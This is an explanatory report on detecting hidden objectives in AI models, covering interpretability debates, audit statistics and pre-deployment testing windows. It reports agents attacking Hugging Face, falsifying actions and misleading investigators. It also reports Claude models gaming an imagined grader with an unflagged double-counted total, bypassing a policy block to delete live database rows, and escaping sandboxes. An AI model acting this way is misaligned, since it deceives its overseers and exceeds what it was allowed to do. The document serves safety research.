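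The attribution has other weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. As an analyst, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators can't rule out that it deliberately misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

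Many agents had no clear explanation of how attacking Hugging Face would help them. They hoped to find something interesting and share it. "Learn how the scorer works" may describe a clearer objective than those agents had, and reading their activations might not have produced a better description.

The terms of the investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An overseer would want to know a model's objective largely to judge whether it would do something worse in other circumstances. The investigation gives a plausible explanation of one episode, but it doesn't show what the same model would do in the next.

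### Objectives that people can't read

Even an overseer who reliably found a system's objectives might not understand them. AISI warns that future systems may have concepts far from anything people can interpret. It proposes testing current tools on AI systems that already exceed human ability in narrow areas, such as chess programs and models of biological data. Chess could be useful because an expert could check whether a supposed concept helps to predict the program's moves, even if the concept has no name.

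Researchers usually work out what a feature means by seeing which words activate it. AISI points out that this method may stop working if future models do most of their reasoning in activations instead of writing it down.

The number of concepts is a problem even when they are familiar. Amodei says Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic uses AI to label features, which helps it handle so many. But the labels are in human language, so the label for an unfamiliar concept may only name the nearest familiar one.

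A mild version of this happened in the Hugging Face investigation. Within days, the agents developed a private vocabulary. For example, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer in a way they thought the scorer would penalize. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The investigators worked out the vocabulary because they could see who wrote each message and what its readers did next.

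The same approach could in principle work on activations. An overseer can change an unfamiliar feature and see how the system's behaviour changes, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels. This would work less well for an objective whose effects appear only after many steps or are too dangerous to try out.

Colognese suggested training a separate model to predict, from a system's internals, the outcome it is heading for, or using the system's own predictions. The forecast could still leave out whatever makes the outcome bad. He also suggested a more cautious rule, under which an overseer lets a system pursue only objectives that the overseer can understand and judge to be good, and shuts it down otherwise. The rule avoids the need to translate everything, but it would stop many harmless systems. It also depends on the detector reporting when it finds something unreadable, and the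 detector might instead report the closest entry on its list.

A reader of Colognese's proposal thought it would be better to build AI with its model of the world separate from its planning and its goals. Another network could then translate the states the system aims for into ordinary language. This would make the objective easier to locate, though that network would still need words for the system's concepts.

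### Amodei and Nanda

In 2025, Amodei wrote that he hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding deception, power-seeking and other faults. But Nanda argued the same year, in a personal capacity, that neither interpretability nor black-box methods are on course to make safeguards highly reliable against superintelligent systems.

Nanda first wrote his argument as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. After reading Amodei's essay more closely, he found that it doesn't explicitly make this claim. He apologised and changed the framing, but stood by his argument and added that he had once believed the claim himself. Amodei says in a footnote that he doesn't mean to imply that interpretability is the only tool for reducing risk.

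Amodei and Nanda agree that ordinary behavioural tests are unreliable against deception. Amodei compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Nanda thinks people underrate how much testers can improve on this. Testers can read or edit a model's written reasoning, question many copies separately and look for contradictions, or set traps. The Sonnet 4.5 results support Amodei's doubts about behavioural tests, while the Hugging Face investigation supports Nanda's confidence in written reasoning, at least for agents that don't try to disguise their reasoning.

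Researchers disagree about whether a model's internals are much better evidence than its outputs. The argument for interpretability is that a model can easily produce the answers its overseers want but can't so easily fake its own computation. Nanda replied that this holds interpretability to a lower standard than competing methods. Even when a model isn't hiding anything, the tools miss things, and researchers have no record of what the model is actually computing to check them against. Large models may also contain many untidy special cases alongside the clean mechanisms that researchers tend to find. He is more hopeful that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned than that it could rule out deception.

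Later results mostly support Nanda on this point. Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, and Mini and colleagues apparently missed part of how the mouse's network pursued cheese, even though they knew what the mouse was looking for.

Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, though he worried that AI might advance too fast for that. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Nanda didn't expect interpretability to get close to high reliability without a major change in how researchers do it or train models. He held this view loosely because he didn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

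These forecasts use different standards, so they conflict less than they seem to. Nanda roughly defined high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A scan that found most problems would meet Anthropic's goal but fall far short of Nanda's standard. Neither forecast has reached its deadline, but Nanda has since become more pessimistic about the ambitious side of the field, and his team has turned to more practical goals.

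Nanda would use interpretability as one layer among several, and the value of a layer depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. If each of three checks misses 10% of dangerous systems and the misses are independent, all three miss together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of cases, which would meet Nanda's standard. If they all miss the same systems, the figure stays at 10%. A system that recognises tests and hides its objective in both its words and its activations would push the result towards the higher figure.

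The practical uses Nanda listed for interpretability have had mixed results. He suggested steering a model's belief about whether it was being tested, and Anthropic did so successfully in the Sonnet 4.5 audit later that year. He also hoped interpretability would help explain strange behaviour. But his own team explained Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning and changing the prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues found that white-box tools didn't improve predictions about what had caused odd behaviour.

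Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, and that any "smoking gun" would most likely come from interpretability. The Hugging Face agents have since provided some evidence of deception, such as the misleading descriptions they attached to malicious material, but it came from reading what they wrote rather than from interpretability. It also does not show the general intent to gain power that worried him most, because the agents were mainly trying to pass a test and seldom reasoned about deceiving people.

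## How much testing fits in before deployment

Amodei worried in 2025 that AI might advance too fast for interpretability to keep up. Overseers could run short of three kinds of time. Lead time is the years before the systems of concern exist, when researchers can try their tools only on stand-ins such as maze solvers and current language models. The testing window is the weeks between the end of a model's training and its release, or its first use inside the company that trained it. Reaction time is how long a running system takes to act on an objective after forming it. More of one kind doesn't necessarily make up for a shortage of another. For example, an extra month of testing does little to help if the overseer's tool takes an hour to analyse an agent that acts within seconds.

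### Lead time

Nobody can measure lead time directly, because nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive, but faster development shortens it. In autumn 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi gives an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28.

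A level of capability that was four years away at the earlier pace would be about 26 months away at 1.88 times that pace, or 21 to 30 months across the confidence interval. Interpretability research could speed up too, since METR's researchers think much of the acceleration comes from AI assistance. But the estimate covers well-specified tasks, and finding a system's objective isn't yet well specified, because researchers still don't know what form the objective would take.

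### Five releases in five months

When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, is dated 9 June. Anthropic followed it with a *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, then one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and one for Opus 5.5. It announced the next pair in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Leaving out its Sonnet models, that makes five releases in 153 days:

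| Model | Date in 2026 | Days since the release before |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | – |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 48 |

The average interval is 38 days, and the two Opus models came 60 days apart. A company can test one model while it trains another, so these intervals don't show how long testing lasted. But a team that audited every model, one at a time, would have had about 38 days for each.

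One reported delay was much longer, at about four months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, cites a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. We can't tell from this how much of that time anyone spent looking for the model's objectives.

There can also be less time for testing than the release date implies, because developers use their models internally first. Before release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had already helped Anthropic's engineers with large software migrations. Anthropic also had a newer model by then. thezvi explains that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of what METR called Model 3, while METR's estimate of the pace of development concerned an internal Model 4. A system with the goal of sabotaging its developer's research could start during internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August,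 accordingly covers both a review before internal deployment and monitoring during internal use.

### What white-box checks found before release

For Opus 5, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates the activations at each token into a short description in ordinary words. An automated investigator built on Claude searched these descriptions for places where the activations seemed to contradict the model's written reasoning or to contain more than the model had expressed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the results.

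Six themes came up most often. The model sometimes represented a task as having a hidden grader to satisfy. It represented some actions as destructive or outside the request while taking them, and some claims as made up while stating them. It represented some users or scenarios as manipulative without mentioning this. It represented notes to its own future sessions as self-preservation. Before some destructive actions, it represented the user as having consented when the user hadn't.

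In one case, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that a receipt fell under several overlapping rules, so adding the charges would count it twice. In its written reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap. The tool's descriptions at those same tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care". The model then reported the double-counted total without a note. Neither the prompt nor the visible text mentioned a grader.

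This comes fairly close to target information, since a guess about what a grader will check could explain the model's choice. The Hugging Face agents also believed there was a strict scorer, but investigators could read about that belief in the agents' written reasoning, which in this case would have revealed nothing. Anthropic's account of the analysis includes no experiment that changed these activations to see whether the model then mentioned the overlap. Such a test would be useful because Karvonen and colleagues found that a tool of this kind didn't improve predictions about what causes a model's behaviour. The self-preservation finding is weaker still, because the descriptions were in the third person and didn't express a wish to survive, and Anthropic doesn't consider them concerning in themselves.

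The choice of material also limited the check. Anthropic ran it mostly on an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training, and used no activations from the final released version. It chose transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. A model that hid an objective behind unremarkable behaviour would have produced few such transcripts, so the white-box check could easily have missed the objective for the same reason as the behavioural monitoring.

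Other checks on Opus 5 were also partial. To look for deliberate underperformance, Anthropic ran what it calls a lightweight black-box audit of 850 transcripts, 200 of them from the final model. An automated grader rated 18 as at all suspicious or strange, and in 16 of those the model had found a way to score extra points and decided against using it. AISI tested a pre-release snapshot for willingness to sabotage AI safety research. When given transcripts in which sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it in 2 of 1,482 samples. AISI warned that it had tried a limited range of scenarios and hadn't covered other routes to harm.

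Neither Anthropic nor AISI blames these gaps on a lack of time. Anthropic says it may skip some resource-intensive investigations for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. A longer testing window therefore might not close every gap, but a few extra weeks would clearly allow time to rerun the autoencoder analysis on the final model.

The November release, Mythos 5.2, followed a similar pattern. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside testers, AISI, METR and Frontier Design, examined the model before release. Anthropic drew on interpretability research, monitoring, internal transcripts and external testing. It also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Mythos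 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. thezvi got the impression from METR's account that METR could run few tests of its own and relied on something close to anecdotes. METR thought it unlikely, but was not certain, that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. This judgement is about the model's capability, not its objective.

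Frequent releases also affect how Anthropic argues that a model is safe. It publishes a full risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Between reports, it describes what has changed since the last assessment. thezvi thinks this is probably unavoidable with so many releases, but fears that a developer could keep dismissing small changes until the original argument no longer holds.

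The original argument can also be too optimistic. In July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5 as very low. By the time it released Mythos 5.1, 39 days later, it had raised the rating to "low" because incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The change was a response to models' behaviour, not to a new objective found by a white-box tool.

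### How many tests a tool would need

Suppose a tool misses a hidden objective with probability p, independently in each test. The chance that it gets through n tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

AuditBench has 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, with four models sharing each behaviour. A tool that found all 14 behaviours in 14 independent tests could still have a miss rate of up to 19.3%, at 95% confidence. With 56 independent tests and no misses, that bound would fall to 5.2%, but the 56 models don't provide that many independent tests because they share behaviours. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 independent tests with no misses.

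Each test needs a model whose objective somebody knows and a team to audit it. If an audit takes three days, one team working every day for eight weeks can finish 18, so 299 audits would need 17 teams. With weekends off, each team could finish 13, and the number of teams would rise to 23. The same calculation for other periods, again without days off, gives:

| Time available | Audits by one team | Upper bound if it misses nothing | Teams needed for 299 audits |
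|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 | 52.7% | 75 |
| 21 days | 7 | 34.8% | 43 |
| 42 days | 14 | 19.3% | 22 |
| 60 days | 20 | 13.9% | 15 |
| 90 days | 30 | 9.5% | 10 |

The 21-day interval is between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and the 60-day interval is between the two Opus models. Three days per audit is an assumption. One researcher solved the game with the reward-seeking model in 90 minutes, but an objective that nobody planted could take far longer to find. The figures also leave out the time needed to make the test models.

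Real tools sometimes miss, and a single miss raises the number of tests needed to bound the miss rate at 1% from 299 to 473. A tool that succeeded in 59% of audits, like the best one on AuditBench, would pass 14 independent tests in a row about once in 1,600 attempts. More testing would measure its failure rate more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

An overseer might not need a miss rate as low as 1%. If one model in 20 had a harmful hidden objective, a tool that missed 19.3% of those models would wrongly clear just under 1% of all models. But nobody knows how common such objectives are, and a developer can't find out from a tool that might be missing them.

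The bound also holds only if the test models are representative of the new model. A tool could find 299 planted objectives out of 299 and still miss every objective that arises in ordinary training. The formula doesn't account for this, and testing a thousand more planted objectives wouldn't help. Reading more transcripts from a single model doesn't increase the sample size either, because the bound depends on how often the tool fails across different models, and transcripts only show how often that one model does something.

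Generalisation therefore affects how much of the testing has to fit in the window. Researchers could build up 299 tests over several years if a tool's record carried over from one model to the next, but otherwise they would have to start again with every new model. Frequent releases help them find out whether it carries over, since they could have tried a tool developed on Mythos 5 in June on four later releases by November. Even so, four successes would leave an upper bound of 52.7% on the failure rate. Success on closely related models would also be weak evidence that a tool would still work after a sudden change. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its August risk assessment.

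### Reading an objective before the system acts

In another case from the Opus 5 analysis, the model tried to delete rows from a live database table, and a policy block stopped it. In its written reasoning, it considered whether to use a workaround or hand the job back to the user. It then used the workaround without asking. The autoencoder's descriptions at the tokens just before it acted suggested that it believed the user had already approved. Anthropic's investigator was reading saved transcripts, but an overseer relying on those descriptions during deployment would have had only a few tokens in which to intervene.

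A slow tool could still be useful if the system needs days of work to achieve its objective, because the overseer has more time to react. For quick actions, the overseer needs either a tool that runs as fast as the system or a rule that makes the system wait, such as requiring approval before any irreversible action.

Monitoring after release is often the answer to a short testing window, and some of it already happens on a large scale. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. On Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It looks mainly for misuse and doesn't try to detect the model's own objectives. It also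 doesn't block anything, so it can't help with reaction time, although Anthropic has other safeguards that work in real time.

Monitoring eases the limit on testing time because it keeps providing evidence after testing ends, which matters most for rare behaviour. During internal use of Opus 5, attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and rarer attempts to access services illegitimately together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 completions, a tester needs about 30,000 completions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, with about 1,000 investigations of many conversations each, might reach that number, but its scenarios may not prompt the behaviour as often as real work does.

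A model's first harmful action may come before anyone notices the objective behind it. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. These and similar cases had minimal impact, but if an action were more serious, learning about it afterwards might be too late.

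### Ways to gain time

Automated auditors mainly help with the limited time for testing, because a developer can run many at once. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes training an AI assistant on experiments on one particular model. The experiments would use about 100,000 small programs, each testing something about the model and run on about 10,000 inputs. The assistant would learn to predict the results, and could then work backwards from a result to the conditions that would produce it.

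To test for a hidden objective, the program takes a possible goal and a type of task, then measures how often the model's responses work towards the goal and how often the model denies pursuing it when asked. The assistant tries to find goals and tasks for which both happen more than 60% of the time, and a person can run the program to check. One advantage is that the assistant proposes the goals, whereas Colognese and Jose's overseer needed a list of them. But the check in this example depends on another AI's judgement of what the model says and does. The check would also miss a system that didn't act on its objective until after deployment.

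The plan also requires about a billion runs on each model it covers. If each run took one second, the runs would take one machine about 32 years, or about 830 machines 14 days. More computing power can therefore save some calendar time, but the assistant's answers still need to be checked on models with known objectives. Automated auditors do little to improve reaction time unless they are also fast enough to run alongside the system.

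Preparing tools on earlier snapshots of a model also leaves more time for testing before deployment, because the work can begin before training ends. It would allow the early checks for deception that Colognese wanted. But later training may change what the tool found. During the later stages of Opus 5's training, for example, the model's stated view of whether Anthropic had a right to create it moved from approval towards disapproval and then partly back. That is an opinion, not an objective, but it shows that a reading from one snapshot can be out of date by the next. Repeating a sample of the earlier tests on the final model would show how much had changed.

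Outside evaluators who work inside a company could start during training too. In September, Amodei proposed giving them access similar to an employee's, including to the training process, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with some. An earlier start eases the limit on the testing window, though it doesn't add any days. The evaluators also need enough access to use white-box tools. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that companies are providing less access than promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

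A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If developers needed one before continuing training, testing would last as long as it took to gather the evidence. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a similar idea of Amodei's, in which a model that reached a certain capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or be deployed. If the standard were a miss rate below 1%, the developer would have to wait for the 299 tests, however long they took. But somebody has to set the standard, and current objective-detection tools couldn't meet a strict one. The developer would then face an indefinite wait or pressure to accept weaker evidence.

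Slower development can extend lead time or the testing window, depending on which stage slows down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction create AI above a specified level of capability. Pacing gives researchers more lead time. In November, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. If the release date moves by the same amount, the testing window shifts later but doesn't get longer. Either way, researchers get at least six more weeks to prepare their tools on existing models.

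Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the wait is meant partly to give human researchers time to study the new model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. These waits lengthen the testing window only for that kind of research, because Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research once it considers that safe.

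By the earlier calculation, one team could complete four audits in 14 days and 30 in 90 days. The longer wait would matter only if the developer assigned people to those audits. Amodei lists interpretability as one of four priorities for any time gained, along with alignment, testing and better day-to-day safety practices. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. Embedded evaluators could check both if they had access to the training schedule.
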